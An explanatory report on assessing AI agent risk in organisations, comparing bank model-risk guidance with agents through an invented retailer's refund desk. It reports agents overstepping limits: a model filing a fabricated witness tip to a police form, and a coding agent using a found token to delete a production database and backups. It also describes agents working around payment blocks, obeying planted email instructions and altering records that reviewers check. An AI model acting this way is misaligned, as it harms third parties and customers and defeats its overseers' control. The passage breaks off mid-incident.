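# Assessing the risks of AI agents in organisations: cascading failure and scope creep

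## What is an AI agent, and what does a risk assessment do?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A language model on its own takes in and produces text. An agent also has tools, which are programs, databases or services it can call to read or change something. For example, a chatbot without tools can tell a customer how to claim a refund, while an agent with access to the payment system can pay the refund.

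Organisations use agents to answer customers, process invoices, change records and write code, and some now let one agent hand work to another. This creates two risks that checking the model's answers can miss. An agent can act outside the job the organisation meant it to do, and one agent's mistake can spread to the other agents and systems that rely on it. These risks arise because agents can take actions. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which announced the Singapore government's guidance for companies in January 2026, agents may have access to sensitive data and may be able to update a customer database or make a payment, so their errors can be unauthorised or mistaken actions. A risk assessment is an organised attempt to find such problems, estimate how likely and how damaging they are, and decide whether the organisation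 can accept them.

### How an agent works

For example, a retailer might use an agent to pay refunds. A customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived cracked, and the agent works in a loop to settle the claim.

1. Ordinary software around the model assembles a text for it, containing the goal, the retailer's refund rules, a list of available tools and the customer's request.
2. The model produces a short piece of text that names an action, such as looking up the order in the sales database.
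3. The software turns that text into a real call to the database, which returns the order.
4. The software adds the result to the text. With the price and date of the order now included, the model produces the next action, perhaps a payment of $45.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message or the software stops the run.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call the surrounding software "scaffolding" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide that the Gradient Institute prepared with support from the Australian government. The guide describes a widely used form of the loop as reason, act, observe. It also cautions against reading too much into such words. Saying that an agent "plans" means that the model produces output people would associate with planning if a person had written it, and doesn't imply anything about what happens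 inside the model.

Unlike a workflow, which is a fixed pipeline that uses a language model at set points, an agent has no order of steps written in advance. If the retailer's program always looked up the order, had a model judge whether the customer's photo showed damage, and then paid or refused the claim, it would be a workflow, and a tester could list every path through it. An agent might look up the order and pay, or it might first open the customer's history, search the refund policy and write to the warehouse. It might also take different steps on two identical claims, because the model's output involves random sampling. This flexibility helps the agent cope with cases nobody foresaw, but it also makes the agent much less predictable.

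The model's text has no effect until another system accepts it as an instruction, and for that the agent needs credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that identifies an account. The software attaches one to each call, and the payment system checks whether the account may make that kind of payment. It cannot check whether this particular customer deserves $45. The worst error an agent can make with a read-only account is a wrong answer, but if the same model, with the same instructions, has an account with payment rights, its errors can cost money.

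Memory can also cause problems. During a run, the model receives text that includes the steps so far, and Reid and colleagues note that as this text grows, an agent may lose earlier instructions or drift from its assigned role. Some agents also store notes between runs, so a customer's claim next week starts with a record of this week's claim. This saves work, but a wrong note can affect later runs that are otherwise unrelated to the first.

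### How common agents are

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents, conducted in May and June 2026, that counts agents separately from other AI. Its definition of an agent is close to the one above, a system that acts in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously. At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. Few respondents reported scaling agents in any given function, and the highest share was 12%, in IT. In consumer goods and retail, respondents most often reported agents in marketing and sales.

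These answers reflect what employees and managers believe about their own organisations, and what one company calls "scaling" another may call a pilot. Estimates of AI adoption also depend heavily on method. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI of some kind. They point out that published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. McKinsey's figure for 2025 was 88% of organisations, while a US Census Bureau survey that December found that 18% of American businesses used AI. The 40% figure for agents is therefore better evidence that agent use is rising among large companies than of how common it is across the economy.

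A French central bank survey suggests that the level is much lower among ordinary firms. In *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed answers from about 7,000 firms, adjusted to represent the sizes and sectors the survey covers, which exclude retail. Early in 2026, 67% of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI. A quarter of those users reported tools in a category that combines coding tools and AI agents. They make up about 17% of all the firms, and an unknown share of them used agents.

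British financial firms report far wider use of AI agents, under tight limits. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, another financial regulator. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Financial Times coverage, 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, meaning they could operate without human involvement. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and the figures are self-reported. People who have to assess these systems may be more concerned that only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

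### How organisations connect agents

The simplest arrangement is a single agent that does a whole job. Several agents that pass work, data or instructions to one another form a multi-agent system, where it also matters which agents can affect which others.

In one common design, a coordinator splits the main task into parts, hands each part to a specialist agent and assembles the results. Handing over a task like this is called delegation, and the agent that receives the task may hold different permissions from the one that sent it. Reid and colleagues observe that the specialists generally cannot see the full task. If the coordinator divides the work badly or picks the wrong specialist, the mistake affects all the work that follows, and no specialist is well placed to notice it.

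Agents can also work as peers. They may share one problem, as when agents with different expertise exchange messages to diagnose a breakdown in a company's infrastructure. Or each may have its own ongoing job. For example, a personnel agent that processes a new employee needs the IT department's agent to open accounts and the finance agent to set up pay. Companies can end up with this second kind of network without designing it, since departments tend to automate their own work first and discover the connections later. Adding agents does not always add errors, because several agents that vote on an answer can correct one another's mistakes. But testing each agent alone will not show how the group behaves.

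The invented retailer's returns desk has four agents with standing jobs and no coordinator. An intake agent reads customers' emails and passes on requests for refunds. A refund agent pays up to $100 at a time. It makes about 2,000 refunds a day, averaging $60, so it pays out roughly $120,000 daily. A stock agent orders replacements after reading the daily figures, which a reporting agent writes. The refund agent's account can also edit customer records, which nobody intended.

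### Scope, permissions and reach

The phrase "what the agent is allowed to do" is too loose for an assessment, as that stray right to edit records shows. It can mean any of three things, which often differ.

The intended scope is the actions the organisation means an agent to take, and the data it means the agent to use, for its task. For the refund agent, this is reading the claim and the order, and paying refunds of up to $100. Granted permissions are what the agent's accounts and credentials formally allow, which here include editing customer records. Reach is everything the agent can in fact read or change, including through other agents and through credentials it finds.

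A list of an agent's permissions does not show its reach. The intake agent has no permission to make payments, but a request it passes on can lead the refund agent to pay $100. The reporting agent's figures determine what the stock agent buys, although the reporting agent cannot place orders itself. If someone had pasted a warehouse password into a customer's record, the refund agent's reach would extend to the warehouse system, even though nobody had granted it access.

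"Scope creep" has two senses, and either can happen without the other. In the first, an agent acts outside its intended scope during a single run. For example, the refund agent might find that the name on an order does not match the name on the customer's account, and edit the record so that the payment goes through. The database would accept the change because the agent's account has permission to make it. In the second, an agent's permissions and uses grow past its intended scope over time. The service team might notice that the refund agent can correct addresses and start sending it address changes. After six months, the agent is doing a second job that nobody has assessed, though it may have followed every instruction.

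A cascading failure occurs when a fault in one agent causes further faults in the agents and systems that depend on it. For example, a wrong daily figure from the reporting agent could lead the stock agent to order thousands of unwanted kettles.

### The three stages of risk assessment

Organisations have a general method for dealing with such possibilities that predates AI agents. *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, sets out guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for any organisation and any type of risk. The guidelines are voluntary good practice. ISO does not offer them for certification, so no supplier can properly present an agent as "ISO 31000 certified". The 2018 edition remains current, and a committee is reviewing a draft of the third edition, which will replace it.

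ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers unexpected good outcomes as well as bad ones. Work on agents usually needs a narrower definition that distinguishes risks from failure modes. A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can fail, and a risk is a failure mode together with its likelihood and consequences. For example, "the refund agent edits a customer's record" is a failure mode. One such edit might correct the spelling of a surname, while another might overwrite the address to which the retailer sends a replacement. The retailer can't rank this failure mode against others until it has assessed how often the edits happen and what their consequences are.

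The assessment has three stages. The questions below follow Reid and colleagues' wording, and the examples apply them to the returns desk.

| Stage | Question | At the returns desk |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What could happen? | The refund agent could edit a customer's record. The stock agent could order from a wrong daily figure. |
| Analysis | What can the organisation measure about likelihood and impact? | Staff count the edits in logs and trial runs, find out who relies on the records, and check whether any existing safeguard would catch a bad edit. |
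| Evaluation | Is the risk acceptable, or does it need treatment? | Managers compare the findings with limits that they set beforehand, and decide whether the agent may keep the right to edit. |

Risk identification includes risks whose source the organisation does not control, such as a supplier changing the underlying model. ISO says that analysis should consider how complex and connected things are, how well existing controls work, and how much confidence to place in the estimates. ISO uses "likelihood" for any chance of something happening, whether expressed in words or in numbers. This helps when assessing a new agent, which has no long record of failures to count. In the 2018 text, ISO notes that any consequence can escalate through "cascading and cumulative effects", but as a general guideline the text gives no procedure for tracing a cascade from the reporting agent to the warehouse.

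Evaluation is the stage whose name causes the most confusion. AI developers use the word for a test of a model's performance, often a score on a standard set of problems. In risk management it means deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A high score can at most serve as evidence in the analysis, and a retailer must still decide how many wrong refunds to tolerate. Reid and colleagues limit their guide to identification and analysis because acceptability depends on the particular use and on the organisation's appetite for risk. Under ISO's guidelines, an organisation should set its criteria before the assessment begins, though it can revise them later. The criteria should specify how much risk it may take and how it will take combinations and sequences of risks into account. Sequences are easy to neglect when agents are connected, because a retailer could set a sensible limit for each of its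 four agents but none for an error that passes through two of them.

If managers find a risk unacceptable, they treat it. They might take away the refund agent's right to edit records, which removes a source of risk, or lower the $100 limit, which reduces the cost of each mistaken payment. They might also stop using the agent for some claims. ISO warns that a control may not have the effect its designers assumed, and that treatment can create new risks. The risk that remains after controls are in place is called the residual risk. Managers should know how large it is, record it and keep it under review. If it is still too high, they treat it further.

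## How does assessing an agent differ from assessing a model?

Banks have assessed mathematical models for decades, and American bank regulators have written the most developed guidance on how to do it. The guidance covers model risk, the potential for loss from decisions based on a model's output. A retailer has no duty to follow it, but an experienced risk manager assessing the refund agent would probably start from this method, so it helps to know which parts of it work on an agent.

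### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011 two US regulators issued joint guidance on model risk: the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve published it as Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7 (SR 11-7). A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017 with technical changes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this history and lists related papers, including a booklet in the OCC's handbook and a 2021 statement on models that help banks comply with money-laundering law.

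On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with new guidance (Federal Reserve SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13). The OCC also withdrew the booklet, the 2021 statement and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

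It isn't clear how voluntary such guidance is in practice. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was labelled guidance. According to the article, examiners will probably keep asking questions under SR 26-2.

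### How the guidance works on a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans. The model takes an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and estimates the chance that the applicant will default within a year. The bank's software approves anyone below 5%, so an applicant who scores 4% gets the loan.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines a model as a complex method or system that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. The part of the bank's system that produces the 4% is therefore a model, while the step that compares 4% with 5% is ordinary software.

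The regulators break model risk into several parts. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its assumptions, complexity and data quality. A scoring model fitted only to years of low unemployment has high inherent risk, because it assumes borrowers will behave the same way in a recession. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can often put a number on it, such as $500 million of loans. Purpose is a judgement about what the bank uses the model for. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher.

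Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, and so how much scrutiny it deserves. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may need only to list it, monitor its performance and check whether its use grows. The regulators describe much more rigorous oversight for material models. A fairly simple model behind $500 million of loans can therefore deserve more attention than a complicated one that forecasts demand in the staff canteen.

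The oversight depends on what the regulators call effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective experts. The experts need to understand the model, to be independent enough to criticise it, and to have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Much of their work is validation, which establishes whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. It usually takes place before the bank first uses the model, and it has three parts:

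1. **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design, including the choice of variables, the assumptions, the data and the developers' own tests. They might ask why the model ignores rent payments.
2. **Outcomes analysis.** Reviewers compare the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 400 should default. If 700 do, the model has badly underestimated the risk or conditions have changed.
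3. **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Scores that worked for salaried employees may fail when the bank starts lending to students.

### Applying the same parts to the refund agent

The refund agent does not fit the definition of a model well. Its language model calculates probabilities for possible next pieces of text, but the retailer uses the resulting payments rather than the probabilities. Most parts of the method still apply to some extent.

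| Part of the guidance | Applied to the refund agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Sources include the language model, its instructions, the tools and the customers' emails | Yes, with a longer list of sources |
| Exposure | The value of refunds leaves out the customer records that the agent can edit | Needs changing |
| Purpose | Paying small refunds looks routine, whatever else the account permits | Needs changing |
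| Effective challenge | Independent experts question the design and can have a permission removed | Yes |
| Conceptual soundness | Reviewers can inspect the system around the language model, but little of the model itself | In part |
| Outcomes analysis | The agent makes no forecast to compare with events, and a correct refund can hide a wrong action | Fails in its usual form |
| Ongoing monitoring | Staff have to watch actions and permissions as well as results, and much more often | Needs changing |

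Exposure is easy to measure for the credit model because its scores affect only the loans the bank sends through it. The same approach gives the refund agent an exposure of about $120,000 a day, or $200,000 if all 2,000 refunds reached the $100 limit. Neither figure includes the harm from a bad edit to a customer's record. If the agent overwrites an address, a replacement kettle may go to a stranger, and the mistake won't appear in the refund budget. A better measure would start from the agent's reach, which includes customer records as well as refunds.

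Purpose has a similar weakness. The retailer does not use the refund agent to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk, so an assessor who followed the guidance's examples could reasonably rank its purpose low. That ranking and a modest exposure would together make the agent nearly immaterial. The retailer would then list the agent and monitor its performance, even though the agent's account could still rewrite the customer database.

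Conceptual soundness is hard to assess for the agent's language model, which the retailer buys from a supplier, and easy to assess for the rest of the agent. In SR 26-2, the regulators accept that a supplier may keep its code, data and methods to itself, but they still advise banks to understand how the supplier designed the model and what data went into it. British financial firms' answers to the Bank of England suggested that buyers can rarely learn this much about a large language model. SR 26-2 offers some substitutes where theory is little help, such as comparing a model with other models.

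The rest of the agent is easy to assess. The retailer wrote its instructions, chose its tools and set up its account, and can inspect all of them. A reviewer who asked why an agent that pays refunds needs to edit customer records would find the unnecessary permission before the agent handled any claims. For these parts, the old method works about as well as it does on a credit model.

### Why outcomes analysis fails

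Outcomes analysis compares an estimate with what actually happened. The refund agent doesn't make estimates, so the retailer has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Checking only whether the agent paid the right amount could miss actions outside its intended scope. Suppose reviewers check 200 claims and find that the agent paid the right amount in 196 of them, or 98%. Those 196 successes could include three claims in which the agent first changed the name on a customer's record so that the payment would go through. To find the problem, the reviewers would need a log of every step and a written statement of the agent's intended scope to compare it with.

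An agent can also change the evidence used to assess it. If the reviewers checked for bad payments by comparing the name on each order with the name on the account, the three claims would pass, because the agent had made the names match. Credit models have a milder version of this problem. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its data cover only the applicants the model favoured, but the model can't change the repayment records of people who got loans.

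Past cases are also harder to reuse when assessing an agent. A bank can rerun a scoring model on last year's applications at almost no cost, and a conventional model will return the same scores. If the retailer reran its agent on last year's emails with the live payment system attached, the agent would pay last year's refunds again. The retailer therefore needs to test the agent in a copy of its systems where payments have no effect. The agent may still take different steps on the same email, so one successful run is weaker evidence than one correct score, and the retailer has to repeat each case.

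The agent is easier to check in one respect. An employee can compare a refund with the order and the returns policy on the same day, while borrowers take months to default. If the retailer makes these checks, it could learn about payment errors sooner than a bank learns about inaccurate scores.

Timing also matters for monitoring. If a bank reviewed the refund agent every quarter, as it might review a credit model, the agent would pay about 180,000 refunds, worth $10.8 million, between reviews. A fault that overpaid one refund in twenty by $10 would cost $1,000 a day, or about $90,000 over the quarter. SR 26-2 doesn't prescribe quarterly reviews. It lets the frequency depend on the model and its materiality, so a sensible reader would already review the agent more often. There are also more changes to watch for. A credit model goes wrong mostly when its data or the world around it changes.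 The refund agent can also go wrong because the supplier updated the language model, someone added a tool, or the intake agent began to summarise emails differently.

### What conventional assessment already covers

In SR 26-2, regulators advise banks to assess model risk "both individually and in aggregate". The aggregate assessment covers interactions and dependencies among models, as well as shared data, assumptions and methods. For example, if a bank's mortgage and credit-card models use the same unemployment forecast, an error in that forecast can make both models less accurate.

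The same reasoning applies at the returns desk, where the stock agent depends on the reporting agent's figures and all four agents may share weaknesses if they use the same language model. An assessor trained on SR 26-2 would look for both problems, but the guidance offers no procedure for following an error from one model to the next. The assessor would also normally work from an inventory of models that people keep up to date. The inventory can record the links that the retailer built, but if the refund agent finds a warehouse password in a customer's record, it gains a link to the warehouse that nobody entered in the inventory.

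The regulators also note that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it. A bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls. Scope creep was therefore already a concern with models, at least in outline.

### Who extends the use, and who acts

Roughly, people extend a model's use and act on its output, while an agent can do both by itself. Both parts of this distinction need some correction.

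The part about acting is too strong, because a bank can approve loans automatically. In the example above, no employee looks at the 4% before the software grants the loan. But people wrote the rule beforehand, and it allows only two results, approval or refusal, so a tester can check both. Nobody has decided beforehand which actions the refund agent will take in response to which email. It chooses each step from everything its tools allow, and there are far too many possible sequences to list. So the difference depends more on who selects the action, and from how many options, than on whether a person is present when it happens.

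The advice in SR 26-2 about extending a model's use fits one sense of scope creep but not the other. A credit-card model can't start scoring car loans by itself. A manager has to decide to use it that way, and someone can ask for a new analysis at that point. The advice applies unchanged when the retailer's service team begins sending address changes to the refund agent, because people have again extended the use. It doesn't fit when the agent edits a record in the middle of a claim to get a payment through, because nobody decided to extend the use and so there was no decision to review. The retailer could catch the edit only by using software to block it or by finding it in the logs afterwards.

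An agent's permissions also affect how much it differs from a model. If an employee had to approve each payment, and the account could not edit records, the refund agent would be little more than a model that recommends refunds. An assessment of an agent therefore has to cover things that model validation usually treats as background, such as the agent's account, its tools and the systems that accept its calls. IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026) also identifies these as the main source of risk. IBM sells AI to banks and has an interest in the subject, but its examples are ordinary ones, such as an agent making a trade, emailing a customer or modifying a database without a person stepping in first.

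### What the regulators left out

SR 26-2's third footnote excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles still apply to other kinds of AI model. For anything the guidance leaves out, the footnote says banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to guide the controls. If a bank built a lending agent that called the credit-scoring model as a tool, SR 26-2 would cover the model but not the agent that decided what to do with the score.

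Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes the exclusion as a sign that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, and argues that banks still have to deal with its risks. The American Banker article on the unanswered questions is more critical. It argues that the OCC was right to stop applying a framework built for deterministic statistical models, since rigid use of it on language models was slowing careful projects, but that removing the framework without replacing it is dangerous. The two readings are compatible, since a large bank with a capable risk department can write its own rules for agents, while a bank that relied on SR 11-7 to tell it what to do no longer has that guidance.

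The regulators said in April 2026 that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" to gather public comments on model risk management and banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December.

Supervisors have meanwhile paid some attention to agents. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. According to its unnamed sources, one question was whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that their umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

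### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published its own framework, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in everyday business. The title is misleading because superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people. In a footnote that cites a recent executive order, the OCC explains that the term now refers to what earlier texts called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it covers even a customer-service chatbot.

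The framework begins roughly where SR 26-2 stops. The OCC notes in another footnote that its model risk principles already apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is more useful for generative and agentic ones. It is written for examiners. As Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports, the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it, and it creates no enforceable standards. Banks will still read it to learn what an examiner may ask.

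The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. It suggests that a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how far the bank lets the system decide and act), and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication is not one of these criteria. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees write internal drafts.

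Under SR 26-2, software that follows fixed rules, with no statistical or economic theory behind it, is not a model, however much money it can move. The OCC's simple agent is therefore not a model, and a bank that looked for risk only in its model inventory would miss it.

The three considerations also change how systems at the returns desk rank for risk. Suppose the retailer replaced the refund agent with a fixed program that paid every claim under $100 if the order existed. The program would be far less sophisticated and wouldn't choose its own steps, but each wrong payment would cost just as much. Now suppose the retailer also used its most advanced language model to draft replies that employees read before sending. The drafting tool would rank lowest, since it can't send anything and a person checks all its work. The refund agent would rank highest, because it can pay money and alter records,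 chooses its own steps, and works without approval.

The framework also contains an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, with a definition of each tier. The OCC offers the tiers as a supplement to an examiner's judgement. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, lists the factors that the OCC considers relevant to classifying a use:

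- the consequence of the decision, and whether the bank can reverse it
- the effect on customers and on finances
- autonomy and the scope of permissions
- the sensitivity of the data
- whether people can explain the result, and where the system came from
- interdependencies with other systems

Several of these fill gaps in the older method. Permission scope would cover the refund agent's right to edit records, which the conventional measure of exposure left out. Reversibility distinguishes between two errors that cost the same at first. The retailer can ask a customer to return a mistaken $60, but it can't recall private details the agent has sent to the wrong person. Interdependencies would cover the stock agent's reliance on the daily figures. A bank may assess each use before it starts and again after a material change.

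Morrison Foerster explain that the framework has two forms of oversight. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice greatly affects cost. If an employee spent one minute on each of the refund agent's 2,000 daily payments, the reviews would take more than 33 hours a day, the work of at least four people. The retailer might require approval only for the riskiest claims and have someone watch the rest, but then most payments would go out before anyone had looked at them.

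According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework, some principles of model risk management may still help with development, validation and monitoring, and banks may adapt the frequency and independence of the work. The reasons for adapting it also caused the trouble with the refund agent: the system changes quickly, does not always give the same result, and may depend on a supplier that updates it continuously. The OCC also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm, in addition to average performance. Someone who looked only at the refund agent's 98% success rate, which measures average performance, could easily miss the three altered records.

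### Is this a separate kind of risk?

The OCC considers that these systems can introduce, amplify or modify risks a bank already manages, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. A wrong payment by an agent is an operational loss, and a loan refused on unlawful grounds is a compliance failure whether an employee, a scoring model or an agent refused it. The OCC tells examiners not to treat these systems as a separate risk category, and it does not require banks to set a separate limit on the risk they accept from them.

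The best argument for this view is that many accidents involving agents have ordinary causes. mhsu2112's *9 seconds* discusses an incident in which an agent made a destructive deletion in a live system, using a credential that had far too much authority. Investigators concluded that the credential had this authority before the agent existed, and that a person or a stolen laptop with the same credential could have triggered the same deletion. Weak backups made the damage worse. A company that filed this under "AI risk" might replace the agent and leave the credential in place. If it used its existing risk categories, the people who already look after credentials and backups would have to fix them.

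Another IBM paper supports a version of the OCC's position. It proposes that banks analyse agents with the tools of model risk management but treat their failures mainly as operational risk events, which affect people, processes and systems. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise argues that examiners can use tools they already have. A new risk category could also cause practical problems. A new AI risk team at the retailer would have to share responsibility for every refund error with the payments team, and each might assume that the other was dealing with it.

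The same incident can be used to argue that agents change the kind of risk. The investigators found that the agent had shortened the time to deletion to nine seconds and had acted without a coherent task authorised by an operator. Ordinary credential controls assume that whoever holds a credential has a job to do with it and that a colleague may notice before the damage is complete, but neither assumption held here. Even if an agent only made old accidents faster, it would still be a problem for controls that depend on people having time to react.

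Their stronger argument concerns connected agents. Each risk category usually has an owner who looks at one part of the business. At the returns desk, the finance team might own refund errors and the warehouse team might own bad stock orders. The refund agent might record refunds in an odd way, leading the reporting agent to misread them and the stock agent to order 3,000 unwanted kettles. Each owner could still truthfully report that its own agent followed its instructions. Reid and colleagues built their guide around failures like this, which come from how agents interact.

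In finance, too, an overly broad category has hidden differences in risk. In the early 2000s, investors and regulators for a time treated all securities with the top AAA rating as similarly safe, whether they were company bonds or complicated products assembled from risky mortgages. The shared rating concealed how differently they could fail. An "operational risk" heading that covers both a mistyped invoice and a chain of agents could hide the same kind of difference.

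Some officials want to go further than either argument requires. Some of the people who spoke to Anand and colleagues thought rogue agents could undermine global financial stability. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the federal agencies, which spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, with state attorneys general, who want Congress to move in the opposite direction. These views concern how much regulation banks need. A legislature could regulate agents strictly and keep classifying their failures as operational risk.

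The two sides disagree less about the refund agent alone than about the returns desk as a whole. The OCC's approach seems adequate for a single agent, because its factors include permissions, autonomy and reversibility, and the likely harms already have owners. It has a gap when several agents are connected. SR 26-2 treats assessing models in aggregate as sound practice. The OCC's framework lists interdependencies as a factor and may help a bank identify how risk spreads, but the OCC adds that the framework implies no requirement to aggregate the risk from these systems. A bank could therefore classify each of its agents carefully and never assess them together, even though the older guidance would have advised it to assess a set of credit models together.

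A new category would not close that gap by itself, since a bank could fill an "AI risk" register with one entry per agent and still not assess the connections between them. Someone needs the job of assessing those connections, and the authority to change an agent that belongs to another department. At the retailer, that person would need to be able to ask the finance team to change how the refund agent records its payments, even though the problem had so far appeared only in the warehouse.

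## How does an agent come to act outside its intended scope?

If the retailer removed the refund agent's permission to edit customer records, the agent could no longer change a name to get a payment through. It could still use a warehouse password it found in a record, because the password works regardless of the agent's own permissions. An assessor therefore has to know how scope creep happens in order to prevent it.

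There are at least five routes, and a single incident can involve more than one.

| Route | Example at the returns desk | What came apart |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited or excessive permissions | The refund agent's account can edit customer records. | Granted permissions are wider than the intended scope. |
| Credentials found during a task | The refund agent finds a warehouse password in a customer's record and uses it. | Reach is wider than granted permissions. |
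| Working around an obstacle | The payment system blocks a $140 refund, so the agent pays $100 and then $40. | Each step is within granted permissions, but the result is outside the intended scope. |
| Planted instructions | A customer's email contains text, addressed to the agent, that asks for a second refund. | The payment is within granted permissions, but an outsider chose it. |
| Growth after approval | The service team starts sending address changes to the refund agent. | Permissions and uses grow, while the approved scope stays the same. |

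### Permissions wider than the job

An agent can start with too many permissions because someone copies them from an existing account. A developer in a hurry might give it the same access as an employee on the returns desk, who can correct addresses, cancel orders and reopen old claims, and has been trained to know which of these need a manager's approval. The agent could then do all of these things without having been taught which ones need approval.

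Many systems also offer only broad permissions. An account that can change a file can usually delete it too, so an agent given a small editing job may also be able to delete the file. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that was asked to renumber pages and deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

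Organisations may try to make up for broad permissions with written instructions, such as "never cancel an order". The model reads these instructions along with the rest of its input. They make some actions less likely, but no other system enforces them, and a list of prohibitions does not cover actions its writer did not foresee.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police while generating example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic described the incident in an October 2026 account of actions it had not intended its Claude models to take. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. On the night of 18 July, the model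 reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case", claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch.

Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The department had not known about the tip, which its system had flagged as spam. The tip never reached homicide investigators, so it did little practical harm. The police still called the delay "unacceptable", with good reason, because only the spam filter had kept a fabricated witness out of a murder inquiry.

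The model needed no account or credential, because anyone can fill in a public form. It could reach every open form on the web, but its intended scope was limited to harmless examples, and the only barrier was an incomplete list of prohibitions. The retailer would have the same problem if it listed what the refund agent must not do and forgot to mention names on accounts. A list of what the agent may do is safer, because if someone leaves an item off, the agent fails to do some legitimate work and a customer or colleague will probably complain.

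### Credentials found during a task

PocketOS, a startup, makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it had a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at work on a routine task. The task was in staging, a practice copy of a system where mistakes should not affect customers. The agent then took these steps:

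1. It met a credential mismatch, meaning that the credentials it was using did not fit the system it was trying to work on.
2. It looked for another credential and found a token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. The token was for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It used the token to send Railway one command, which deleted a storage volume. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on.
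4. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the command deleted those as well.

The deletion took nine seconds. The company's founder, Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

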